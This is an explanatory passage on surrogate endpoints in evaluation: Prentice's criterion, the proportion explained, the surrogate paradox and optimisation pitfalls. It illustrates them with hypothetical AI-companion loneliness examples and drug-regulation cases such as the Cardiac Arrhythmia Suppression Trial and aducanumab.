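A test on the surrogate can find a large effect even when the late outcome is equally common in the groups being compared. Prentice expected that ignoring such cases would usually be harmless, but said that investigators should justify doing so from what they know about how risk varies with the surrogate. That might be difficult with AI companions. A product that gives some isolated people confidence and draws some sociable people away from their friends would produce this pattern, and the average would hide the harm to the sociable people.

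### Breast screening

Prentice applied the criterion to mammography, where researchers wanted to evaluate screening programmes without waiting for data on deaths from breast cancer. Some of his colleagues were studying whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could replace death as the outcome. An investigator might, for example, call a cancer advanced if the tumour is at least 2 cm across and has spread to some lymph nodes.

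The criterion holds only if women without an advanced diagnosis have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they were screened. In practice, the advanced category has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out pose little danger. Women with an advanced diagnosis must also have the same risk whether or not they were screened. That calls for a narrow category, because in a broad one the screened women might have milder or more treatable cancers than the unscreened women. A definition that meets one requirement may easily fail the other. Prentice suggested testing the two requirements separately in data that included both diagnoses and deaths, and noted that a more complicated surrogate might be necessary.

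Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) report in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* that three recent systematic reviews came to very different conclusions about whether advanced stage can replace cancer deaths as the outcome measured in screening trials. Screening might catch some tumours early that would otherwise have been advanced at diagnosis, but those tumours might be just as deadly as if doctors had found them late. In their lung cancer simulation, 90% of patients diagnosed at an advanced stage die of the disease, compared with 10% of those diagnosed early. If screening moved 100 patients with such tumours from the advanced group to the early group, it would appear to prevent 80 deaths without actually preventing any. Stage would still predict outcomes very well for patients whose diagnosis screening had not changed.

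### A surrogate for one product may fail for another

Prentice defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared, and thought it impractical to look for one that would work for every treatment. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could help compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, because those programmes work by getting people to smoke less. The records would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who keep smoking.

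Measures of AI use have the same limitation. Seeing friends less often might be a reasonable surrogate for the later harm from a companion feature that takes up people's evenings. It would be a poor surrogate if a chatbot didn't change how often people saw their friends but made those friends seem less rewarding, as the agreeable chatbot in the three-week trial may have done.

Prentice allowed some extension to related treatments. If advanced cancer proved to be a sound surrogate in evaluating a standard screening programme, it might also serve for other screening schedules. Buyse and Molenberghs are more cautious, and warn that even a formally validated surrogate is open to question when a new treatment works differently from earlier ones. Evaluators of chatbots have to decide whether a new model is a variation on the last one or in effect a new treatment. Statistical tests of the surrogate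 in old data cannot answer that, and evaluators will face the question repeatedly when developers replace their models within a year.

### The proportion explained

In the invented example, the feature harmed people only by leading them to cut back. Suppose it also harms them in another way, perhaps by getting them used to a companion that never disagrees. This direct effect raises the risk of persistent loneliness by 5 percentage points, to 45% for people who cut back and 15% for people who don't. The total for users with the feature becomes 0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 15% = 24%.

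The feature now raises persistent loneliness by 8 percentage points, from 16% to 24%. Cutting back accounts for 3 of those points and the direct effect for the other 5. The three-month results, however, are the same as before. An evaluator who combined them with the old rates of 40% and 10% would forecast an increase of 3 points instead of 8.

Freedman and colleagues proposed a measure of how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate captures. The *proportion explained* is the total effect minus the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, divided by the total effect. Here it is (8 − 5) / 8 = 0.375. Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect*, use a version that builds the same number from its parts:

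proportion explained = δγ / τ

In this formula, δ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate (10 points), γ is the difference in risk between untreated people with and without the surrogate (30 points), and τ is the treatment's total effect on the outcome (8 points). The formula gives 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.08 = 0.375. If a treatment has a late effect, a surrogate that satisfies Prentice's criterion scores 1.

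Freedman and colleagues tried their measure on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The trial followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. After the first year, 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. Adjusting for each man's cholesterol at one year halved the estimated effect, so the proportion explained was 0.50. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which Freedman and colleagues say is too wide to be useful.

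The interval is so wide because the total effect is the denominator, and when it is small, a small error in it changes the result a great deal. If the invented trial had 300 users in each group, the 95% interval for the 8-point effect would run from about 1.6 to 14.4 points. Even if the investigators knew that cutting back contributed exactly 3 points, the proportion explained could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8.

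Freedman and colleagues calculate that the total effect should be at least four times its standard error before an investigator can estimate the proportion explained by a surrogate with reasonable precision. The cholestyramine effect was only about twice its standard error. Even if the effect were four times its standard error and the surrogate explained all of it, a trial like that one would have a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explained more than half of the effect but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three-quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that investigators who knew the effect on the late outcome that precisely would no longer need a surrogate.

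The measure can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 without any error in the data. Suppose that the feature's direct effect is a benefit of 2 points, perhaps because it teaches people to cope better with being alone. Persistent loneliness then rises from 16% to 17%. Cutting back still adds 3 points to a total effect of 1 point, so the proportion explained is 3. If the direct benefit is 5 points, loneliness falls to 14% and the proportion explained is −1.5. Neither number is a proportion of anything. (The reverse case, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome, is the surrogate paradox.)

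The share of an effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a surrogate explains 0.50 of an effect measured in log odds but 0.73 of the same effect measured in excess odds. There is often no good reason to prefer one scale to the other.

The proportion explained also doesn't necessarily show how much harm would disappear if someone could stop users from cutting back. It can differ from this causal share because people who cut back may differ from others in ways that also affect their loneliness. Taylor and colleagues simulated a million populations with known causal shares. Among populations with a proportion explained between 0 and 1, the correlation between the proportion explained and the causal share was only 0.23. When they kept only populations that resembled real trials in their observable features,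 the correlation fell to 0.09. The two numbers agreed better when people's outcomes depended on the final value of the surrogate and not on how they had reached it, but a trial that randomises only the treatment cannot check that assumption.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad surrogate

Direct effects are one reason an early measure can predict who will do badly and still mislead us about a treatment. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe two others: confounding, and changes in care that follow from the early result.

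Confounding could arise in the companion example. Suppose that the 20% of users who would cut back without the feature are mostly depressed, and that their depression leaves many of them lonely five years later. The feature leads another 10% to cut back because they enjoy talking to the companion. These people are not depressed, and their risk of persistent loneliness stays at 10%. Cutting back still predicts loneliness very well, since without the feature, people who cut back have four times the risk of those who don't. But the feature increases cutting back without increasing depression, so overall loneliness is 16% with or without it.

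Changes in care can make a surrogate less predictive even when it causes the outcome. Doctors may treat cancer patients more aggressively if they respond poorly at first, and if the extra treatment works, patients on a drug with a lower response rate may survive as long as those on a drug with a higher one. Similarly, if a developer monitored users for signs of withdrawal and helped those who showed them, those signs could become a worse guide to what happens later.

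Buyse and colleagues use the example of breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery to show that an early measure can predict a late outcome without being a reliable surrogate for it. In some of these patients, the tissue removed during surgery contains no invasive cancer, a result known as a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse and other later events that the other patients had. Yet across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. This estimate is uncertain because there were only 12 trials and they tested very different treatments. Still, drug developers could not assume from the strong association among patients that raising the response rate would reduce later events.

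### Scores computed by AI models

AI models can now predict many outcomes from scans, heart tracings or text, and evaluators may want to use these predictions as surrogates. For example, an evaluator might use a model to predict loneliness from users' messages before and after the launch of a companion feature, and treat any rise as the feature's effect. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) examines when this kind of comparison works. The study used heart tracings, but its argument does not depend on the type of data.

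In Dean and colleagues' method, a model learns to predict a late outcome, such as heart failure, from the tracings of untreated patients. Investigators then give the model one tracing from before a treatment and one from after it, and take the difference between its two predictions as the treatment's effect. This is right only if the tracing and the outcome are related in the same way in treated patients as in untreated ones, so whatever the treatment does to the heart has to show up in the tracing. Dean and colleagues stress that this requirement, a form of Prentice's criterion, is much stronger than accurate prediction.

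In one simulation, two hidden factors determined each patient's outcome, and the treatment changed only one of them. One model used data that recorded the treated factor perfectly and the other factor poorly, while a second model used data with the reverse pattern. Each model explained about 51% of the variation in outcomes, so nobody could have told from their accuracy which one estimated the treatment effect better. The true effect, calculated from the simulation's formulas, was about 0.66. The first model's estimate was off by only 0.01, while the second's was too low by 0.53, or around four-fifths of the true effect.

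Dean and colleagues found a similar problem in real patients. They trained a model to predict heart failure over 15 years. When comparing a patient who would develop the disease with one who would not, it gave the first a higher risk about 85% of the time. They then applied it to women with breast cancer who had received anthracyclines or trastuzumab. Both treatments raise the risk of heart failure, probably by different mechanisms. The model's uncorrected predictions recovered the effect of anthracyclines better than that of trastuzumab. This result is only suggestive, because just 195 patients were on trastuzumab and the comparison figures came from observational data.

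A score is easier to justify as a surrogate when the AI model only automates a measurement that researchers have already validated, such as a pathologist's reading of a tissue sample. A loneliness score computed from messages is not based on such a measurement. An AI companion could change the score by changing how people write, without changing how lonely they are. Encouraging them to talk about their feelings could raise it, for example, and teaching them a cheerful tone could lower it. This could happen even if the scoring model was highly accurate for people who had never used the companion.

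### Why early data cannot settle the question

The versions of the invented example differ only in what happens to people with the feature after the three-month survey. In each version, the feature raises the share of people who cut back, from 20% to 30%.

| What the feature does | Lonely at five years, among feature users who cut back | Among other feature users | Among all feature users | Change from 16% |
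|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms people only by making more of them cut back | 40% | 10% | 19% | +3 points |
| Also does 5 points of direct harm | 45% | 15% | 24% | +8 points |
| Also brings 5 points of direct benefit | 35% | 5% | 14% | −2 points |
| Makes more people cut back, with no lasting effect | 30% | 10% | 16% | None |

Only the feature in the first row meets Prentice's criterion. Three-month data from a trial of any size could not identify it, because the rows differ in the five-year outcomes of people who had the feature. Knowledge of how a product works can make one row more plausible than another, and Prentice thought such knowledge would usually be needed in addition to data. But it provides weak support when nobody understands the mechanism, as with most suspected harms of chatbots.

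Even when investigators have the late outcomes, they can reject the criterion more easily than they can confirm it. If the treatment still has a clear effect on *T* after adjustment for *S*, the surrogate fails the criterion. If the remaining effect is not significant, the surrogate may be sound, or the trial may be too small to detect the effect. In the cholestyramine trial, the remaining effect was not significant, so the data were consistent with the criterion, but the best estimate was that the surrogate explained only half of the drug's benefit.

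Poor measurement can cause the opposite mistake, making a good surrogate look incomplete. Freedman and colleagues note that cholesterol varies within the same person, so adjusting for a single reading removes too little of the effect. A one-question measure of isolation would have the same weakness.

*Informed decision‐making* lists more than thirty later methods for evaluating surrogates, and Sasieni and colleagues say that people who need to justify a surrogate to regulators do not often use Prentice's criterion or the proportion explained. One difficulty is that both require comparing people by something that happened after randomisation. People who cut back with the feature may differ from those who cut back without it, as in the example of the depressed users, so randomisation no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Many of the alternatives rely on results from several trials, but those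 trials also need to have measured the late outcome.

A fairly small number of late outcomes can help correct an estimate based on an early measure. In the simulation by Dean and colleagues, the investigators learned the true outcomes of 5% of patients, compared them with the model's predictions and corrected the estimate for the average error. For the model that had missed most of the effect, this removed nearly all of the bias. The corrected estimate was also more precise than one that used the observed outcomes alone. A developer could do something similar by following a random sample of a feature's users for five years, but could make the correction only at the end of that period.

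Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measures would ever meet his standard. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the men who received help had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol by the end than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. He suggested that the benefit of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to arrive and may never fully make up for the years of high risk. If loneliness works the same way, a person who gives up an AI companion after three years and scores normally on a questionnaire a month later could still have a higher risk than someone who never used one.

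## How can an early measure improve while the late outcome worsens?

In one version of the hypothetical companion feature, more people had cut back on seeing friends at three months, but fewer were persistently lonely after five years. An evaluator who rejected the feature based on the three-month result would have deprived users of a benefit. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the developer releases the feature to everyone after the three-month results improve, and more people end up lonely than if nobody had built it.

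Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They define it as a case in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the late outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the late outcome. Knowing the direction of the first two effects is therefore not enough to infer the direction of the treatment's effect on the late outcome. Many later papers use a looser definition, in which a better surrogate must be associated with a better outcome but need not cause it.

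VanderWeele (2013) identified three reasons an early measure, or surrogate, can improve while the late outcome worsens, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains them. The treatment may affect the outcome directly, in the opposite direction to its effect through the surrogate. There may be confounding, where another factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others.

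### A harmful direct effect

In the loneliness example without the feature, 20% of users cut back on seeing friends and 16% end up persistently lonely (40% of those who cut back and 10% of everyone else). Suppose the developer redesigns the companion to urge users to keep up with their friends, after which only 10% cut back. If nothing else changed, 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 10% = 13% of users would end up persistently lonely.

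But the companion also never disagrees with anyone, and getting used to that adds 5 percentage points to every user's risk. The overall rate of persistent loneliness is then 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 15% = 18%, a rise of 2 points, even though the early measure has halved. Any direct harm above 3 points would turn the expected benefit into a loss.

A stronger correlation between the two measures would not prevent this. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows why with two straight lines. Suppose everyone's loneliness score after five years is exactly twice their isolation score at three months if they don't have the feature, and exactly three times if they do. The early score predicts the late one perfectly in each group. But if the feature lowers the average early score from 10 to 8, it raises the average late score from 20 to 24.

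An investigator who knew both lines in advance could forecast that rise correctly. But the line for people with the feature would have to come from earlier studies, and that line probably differs from one intervention to another.

### Confounding

Depression could again explain why people who cut back are lonelier later. Suppose the 20% who cut back are exactly the depressed users. If the redesigned companion gets half of them to go out again but does nothing for their depression, their risk stays at 40% and the overall rate stays at 16%. An evaluator who relied on the old association would have forecast 13%.

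Nobody is worse off yet, but there is no benefit to offset other harms, so a direct harm of a single point would leave users lonelier.

Confounding can also reverse the result without any direct effect. Perhaps depressed people do better if they withdraw for a while, and being pushed to socialize raises their risk of loneliness from 40% to 50%. Loneliness then rises to 0.10 × 40% + 0.10 × 50% + 0.80 × 10% = 17%. Before the redesign, people who cut back were four times as likely to end up lonely as those who did not, so cutting back looked harmful even though it protected them.

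### An improvement in the wrong people

The paradox can arise even if the surrogate causes loneliness and the feature affects loneliness only through it. Suppose 90% of users live with other people and 10% live alone, and 20% of each group would cut back on going out without the feature. The companion's reminders get some users who live with others to go out more, but those who live alone tend to stay in and talk to the companion.

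| Users | Share of all users | Feature's effect on cutting back | Effect of cutting back on risk of loneliness | Feature's effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live with others | 90% | −10 points | None | None |
| Live alone | 10% | +30 points | +50 points | +15 points |
| Everyone | | −6 points | +5 points on average | +1.5 points |

The share of people who cut back falls by 6 points overall, and cutting back raises the risk of loneliness by 5 points on average. Multiplying these averages predicts that the feature will reduce loneliness by 0.3 points. It actually raises loneliness by 1.5 points, because the people it kept from cutting back would not have been at greater risk of loneliness if they had.

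Unlike the other two causes, this one can show up in the early data. An evaluator who split the three-month results by living arrangements would find the 30-point rise among people who live alone. But the evaluator would have to think of that split, and the trial would need enough people who live alone to give a clear result. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, who developed ways to estimate the risk of the paradox for separate groups of patients, warn that a new trial may expose people to more risk than past trials suggest if it enrols a different mix of people. If 20% of the companion's users lived alone, cutting back would still fall by 2 points, but the harm would double to 3 points.

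### Principal stratification

In the last example, 10% of the people who cut back without the feature live alone, compared with 36% of those who cut back with it. Comparing the two sets of people directly would mix up the effect of the feature with the effect of living alone.

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a remedy in 2002. They sorted people by what would happen to their surrogate under each treatment, whichever one they actually received. With a yes-or-no surrogate this gives four groups, known as *principal strata*. For the redesigned companion with the harmful direct effect, the groups might look like this:

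| What the user would do | Share of users | Lonely without the feature | Lonely with the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut back either way | 10% | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Cut back only without the feature | 10% | 40% | 15% | −25 points |
| Cut back only with the feature | 0% | | | |
| Never cut back | 80% | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Everyone | | 16% | 18% | +2 points |

The feature cannot change which of these groups a user belongs to, just as it cannot change a user's age. Within each group, chance alone decides who has the feature, so the comparison is fair. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that with a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate it does not change, and some effect among the others. Here the 90% of users whose behaviour stays the same become 5 points lonelier, which shows that the feature harms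 them directly.

Investigators cannot fill in this table from a trial, because each user either has the feature or does not, and they see only one of the two behaviours they need. A user who has the feature and still sees her friends may be someone who would see them either way, or someone who would have cut back without the feature.

Even the sizes of the groups are uncertain. Suppose a trial finds that 20% of users cut back without the feature and 10% with it. That result is consistent with the shares in the table, but also with 20% of users cutting back only without the feature, 10% only with it and 70% never cutting back. Investigators could rule out the second possibility by assuming that the feature never makes anyone cut back, but a larger trial would not test that assumption.

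Knowing the strata perfectly would still not rule out the paradox. Chen and colleagues found that a surrogate can meet the principal-stratification standard and still give the wrong direction for the late outcome. In the example of people who live alone, the feature has no effect on anyone whose behaviour it leaves unchanged, as the standard requires, but it still makes users lonelier overall.

In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score a surrogate by how much it improves a guess about each person's treatment effect, compared with guessing no effect. The score depends on how people's results with the treatment relate to their results without it, which no trial can reveal. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a wide range of relationships that would fit the data, instead of assuming a convenient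 one. They find the lowest score across that range for each way of using the surrogate, then choose the way whose lowest score is highest. If that score is near zero, the data give little safe support for using the surrogate.

This caution makes predictions somewhat less accurate, and the method requires a trial that has already measured the late outcome. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the method by using the change in patients' kidney function over 18 months as a surrogate for the change over two years. A surrogate for loneliness would have to predict an outcome far more than six months ahead.

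### Harm to individuals behind a good average

Even when a surrogate correctly indicates whether a treatment helps on average, the treatment can harm many people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed an example in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. The outcome is good for 50% of people with a poor surrogate and 75% of people with a good one. These rates are the same with and without the treatment, so the Prentice criterion holds. The treatment raises the overall share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points.

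Yet 23.5% of people in the example have a bad outcome with the treatment but would have had a good one without it. The average still improves because another 26.5% have a good outcome only with the treatment. The Prentice criterion concerns the overall outcome rate at each value of the surrogate, and that rate stays the same when the treatment's direct harms to some people offset its direct benefits to others.

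An AI companion might give some shy users the confidence to make friends and make a similar number of others dependent on it. The trial would not reveal how many people it had harmed, because the overall results could be the same if 3% of users gained and nobody lost. Ma and colleagues found that only one standard rules out such hidden harm without further assumptions. It requires that the surrogate have just two values and that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. If the surrogate has three or more values, meeting the second condition does not rule out hidden harm.

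### Optimising the surrogate

Developers try many versions of a product and keep the ones that score best. If they choose versions by the surrogate, it can stop predicting the late outcome. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

One reason is that the easiest cases to change are often the least important. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* gives the example of adenomas, some of which are "bad" and could become bowel cancer, while others are "innocent". A treatment that mostly prevents innocent adenomas will lower the total but do little to prevent cancer. If it also makes the bad ones more common or more dangerous, cancer can increase while the total falls.

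The same could happen with friendships. Suppose half the users who cut back are merely busy and have the usual 10% risk of lasting loneliness, while the other half are withdrawing from people and have a 70% risk. Their average risk is still 40%. Calendar reminders might stop all the busy users from cutting back, but none of the withdrawing users. The share of users who cut back would then fall from 20% to 10%, while the share with lasting loneliness would stay at 16%.

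Optimisation can also help at first and then do harm as it continues. Suppose the developer keeps revising the companion to stop people from seeing less of their friends. The first revision suggests outings. Later ones plan each meeting and prompt the user with things to say, so people see their friends but rely on the companion to get through the evening. The earlier risks of 40% and 10% still apply, and the direct harm adds to both.

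| Version | Cut back at three months | Direct harm | Lonely at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | None | 16% |
| First revision | 15% | None | 14.5% |
| Second revision | 10% | 2 points | 15% |
| Third revision | 5% | 5 points | 16.5% |

The early measure improves with each revision. An evaluator who followed users of the first revision for five years would find that it had worked, and might reasonably approve the later revisions on the same evidence. But the third revision, which has the best early score, has the worst late outcome. A developer who trained a model directly on the early measure would be doing the same kind of search over many more possible changes, and would know less about what produced each improvement.

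Evaluators can partly protect themselves by keeping a second measure that the product team neither sees nor trains on. In this example, they might ask users how they feel after an evening with friends. But if the team learns which versions fail that test and revises them until they pass, the second measure becomes a target too.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Statisticians have found conditions that together guarantee the right direction. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out a version from Parast and colleagues. If higher scores are better for both the surrogate *S* and the late outcome *T*, the paradox cannot occur when:

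- **a better surrogate never goes with a worse outcome:** P(*T* > *t* | *S* = *s*) does not fall as *s* rises, with or without the treatment
- **the treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range:** P(*S* > *s*) is at least as high with the treatment as without it, for every *s*
- **the treatment does no harm at a given surrogate score:** P(*T* > *t* | *S* = *s*) is at least as high with the treatment as without it, for every *s*

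The proof turns the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. The first improves the untreated group's surrogate scores to match the treated group's. This cannot make the average outcome worse, because better scores never go with worse outcomes. The second replaces the untreated group's outcome rates at each score with the treated group's, which are at least as good. The treated group's average outcome is therefore no worse than the untreated group's.

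In each example above where loneliness rose while cutting back fell, the condition about harm at a given score was the one that failed. With the harmful direct effect, the risk among people who did not cut back rose from 10% to 15%. When the companion pushed depressed users into company, that risk rose to about 14%. When the feature drew in people who lived alone, the risk among those who cut back rose by about 13 points.

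This is also the hardest condition to check. An evaluator can test whether a new feature improves the surrogate across its range as soon as the three-month results arrive. An older study can show whether a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, at least for people who never had the feature. But only the late outcomes of people who have used the feature can show whether it does harm at a given score. The requirement is stricter when investigators measure the surrogate repeatedly. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026), it must hold at all times and for every history of the surrogate.

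Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that confirming the conditions in an earlier study protects a new study from the paradox only if the surrogate and the outcome are related in the same way in both. They consider this unlikely. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a surrogate that violates one may still show the right direction of the effect on the outcome.

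Their alternative is to take the relationship between surrogate and outcome in the earlier study, generate many altered versions of it, and calculate what each would imply for the new treatment. If small alterations often turn the expected benefit into harm, the surrogate is unsafe to rely on. For the redesigned companion, the critical alteration is 3 points of extra risk, which would cancel the forecast benefit. An evaluator can learn from this calculation how much hidden harm would reverse the decision, but not whether the companion causes that much.

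That judgement has to come from knowledge of the product. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns VanderWeele's causes into three questions for an evaluator: might the treatment harm people directly, might confounding explain the association, and might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the evaluator can be more confident in the surrogate, though the answers are subjective. Experience with similar products can inform them, and most industry practitioners at a workshop described in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) did not consider reversals between short-run and long-run effects a common concern. "Probably not" is harder to defend for companion chatbots. They could plausibly affect loneliness in ways that do not involve how often people see friends, lonely people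 are more likely to seek them out, and users differ greatly in how much other company they have.

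## When have early measures misled drug regulators?

Many people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, treating suppression as a surrogate for a lower risk of death. In a later randomised trial, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

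### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The assumption had seemed reasonable. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, causing extra beats in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors feared these beats could turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) noted that the beats also predicted death from heart disease, independently of how weakly the heart was pumping. But according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, a 1983 review of the existing trials found no evidence that patients who took the drugs lived longer.

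The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 and enrolled people who had had a heart attack in the past two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Patients first took the drugs open-label, and investigators randomised only those whose extra beats fell by 80% to 90% (2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*). Everyone in the randomised comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

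In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The final count covered 1,498 patients, followed for an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

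The totals, which NEJM Journal Watch also gives, work out to death rates of 8.3% for patients on the drugs and 3.5% for those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Monitoring for milder side effects would not have revealed the danger. Patients on the drugs had no more fainting, non-fatal heart attacks or heart failure than patients on placebo. Pratt and Moye write in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the deaths were especially surprising because the patients in CAST had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. The investigators could not establish why the drugs killed people. The results would fit a direct effect on the heart, which is one of the known causes of the surrogate paradox.

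The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the rules to enrol higher-risk patients. In August 1991, they stopped that part early as well because too many patients were dying (Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, had produced a similar warning in 1980, but its investigators did not publish the results until 1993. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. This comparison left out the patients who had died. Of the 48 people who started on lorcainide, 9 had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmias and noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival.

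The number of people the drugs killed in ordinary use is disputed. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States when use peaked in the late 1980s. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues checked such claims against sales and national death rates in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. Deaths from coronary disease fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales were near their highest, and to 103 in 1990, after CAST. They concluded that the drugs could not have caused between 6,000 and 25,000 extra deaths a year. In a population of about 245 million, that range is roughly 2 to 10 deaths per 100,000. An increase of 10 would be hard to miss, but ruling out an increase of 2 is less certain because it depends on accurately predicting the death rate without the drugs.

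The CAST result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied it to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not study. A surrogate that fails in one group of patients may not fail in another.

### Other ways to be misled

In CAST, the drugs did exactly what doctors wanted to the surrogate and killed patients anyway. Other surrogates have misled people for different reasons.

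One reason a surrogate can mislead is that it measures only part of what matters. *using surrogate markers for disease* (2024), a physician's commentary, describes trials of high-dose fluoride for osteoporosis. The patients' bones became much denser but also more brittle, so the patients had more fractures. A bone density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains but shows little of its internal structure.

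In February 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate, but the company must still run trials of the real benefit. The surrogate here was progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that four later trials did not confirm the benefit. Patients on the drug lived no longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment. The FDA withdrew approval for this use in November 2011.

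A change in the surrogate can also be too small to matter. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, make almost none of the protein dystrophin. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise patients to at least 10%. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen (Exondys 51) even though patients in its trials had less than 1% and showed no improvement in a walking test. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that two similar drugs had made no significant difference to how well patients climbed stairs after 96 weeks.

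The FDA approved aducanumab (Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brain. The agency's outside advisers had voted against approval, and three resigned over the decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA statisticians had found no association in the main trials between the change in amyloid and how patients fared. The physician's commentary cites a meta-analysis, which combines results from several trials. It found that a 0.1-unit fall in amyloid was associated with an improvement of 0.09 points on an 18-point dementia scale. A difference of less than half a point on that scale is not clinically meaningful. The drug's maker, Biogen, took it off the market in 2024.

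Amyloid may still have some value as a surrogate. Another drug that clears it, lecanemab (Leqembi), slowed patients' decline by about 27%, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023 (Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*).

Some surrogates work for one type of drug and fail for another. Trials of statins strongly support lower LDL cholesterol as a surrogate. Torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol by a different mechanism, but its maker abandoned it before approval when a large trial found more deaths among people taking it. Similarly, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar, as *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* notes, but European regulators later took it off the market over fears that it caused heart attacks. That case is less clear, because the FDA later decided the evidence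 of harm was weaker than it had thought and lifted its own restrictions.

Sometimes the first result on the surrogate is wrong. The FDA approved an injection of the hormone 17-OHPC (Makena) because it appeared to prevent premature births, which should have meant healthier babies. A larger trial then found that the injection did not prevent premature births, which showed that the drug did not work even if premature birth is bad for babies.

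### Surrogates that held up

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is probably the best-known successful early measure. *Surrogate outcomes* examines decisions by the Canadian reviewers who advise public drug plans. They accepted viral load as evidence in every HIV drug submission, but rejected blood-sugar control as evidence for two of three type 2 diabetes pills.

HIV causes AIDS, and HIV drugs help patients by stopping the virus from multiplying, so viral load should capture most of the drugs' benefit. Even this surrogate is incomplete. In a commentary, a physician describes a patient whose virus had been undetectable for ten years but whose immune cells never recovered, and who developed cancer and repeated infections.

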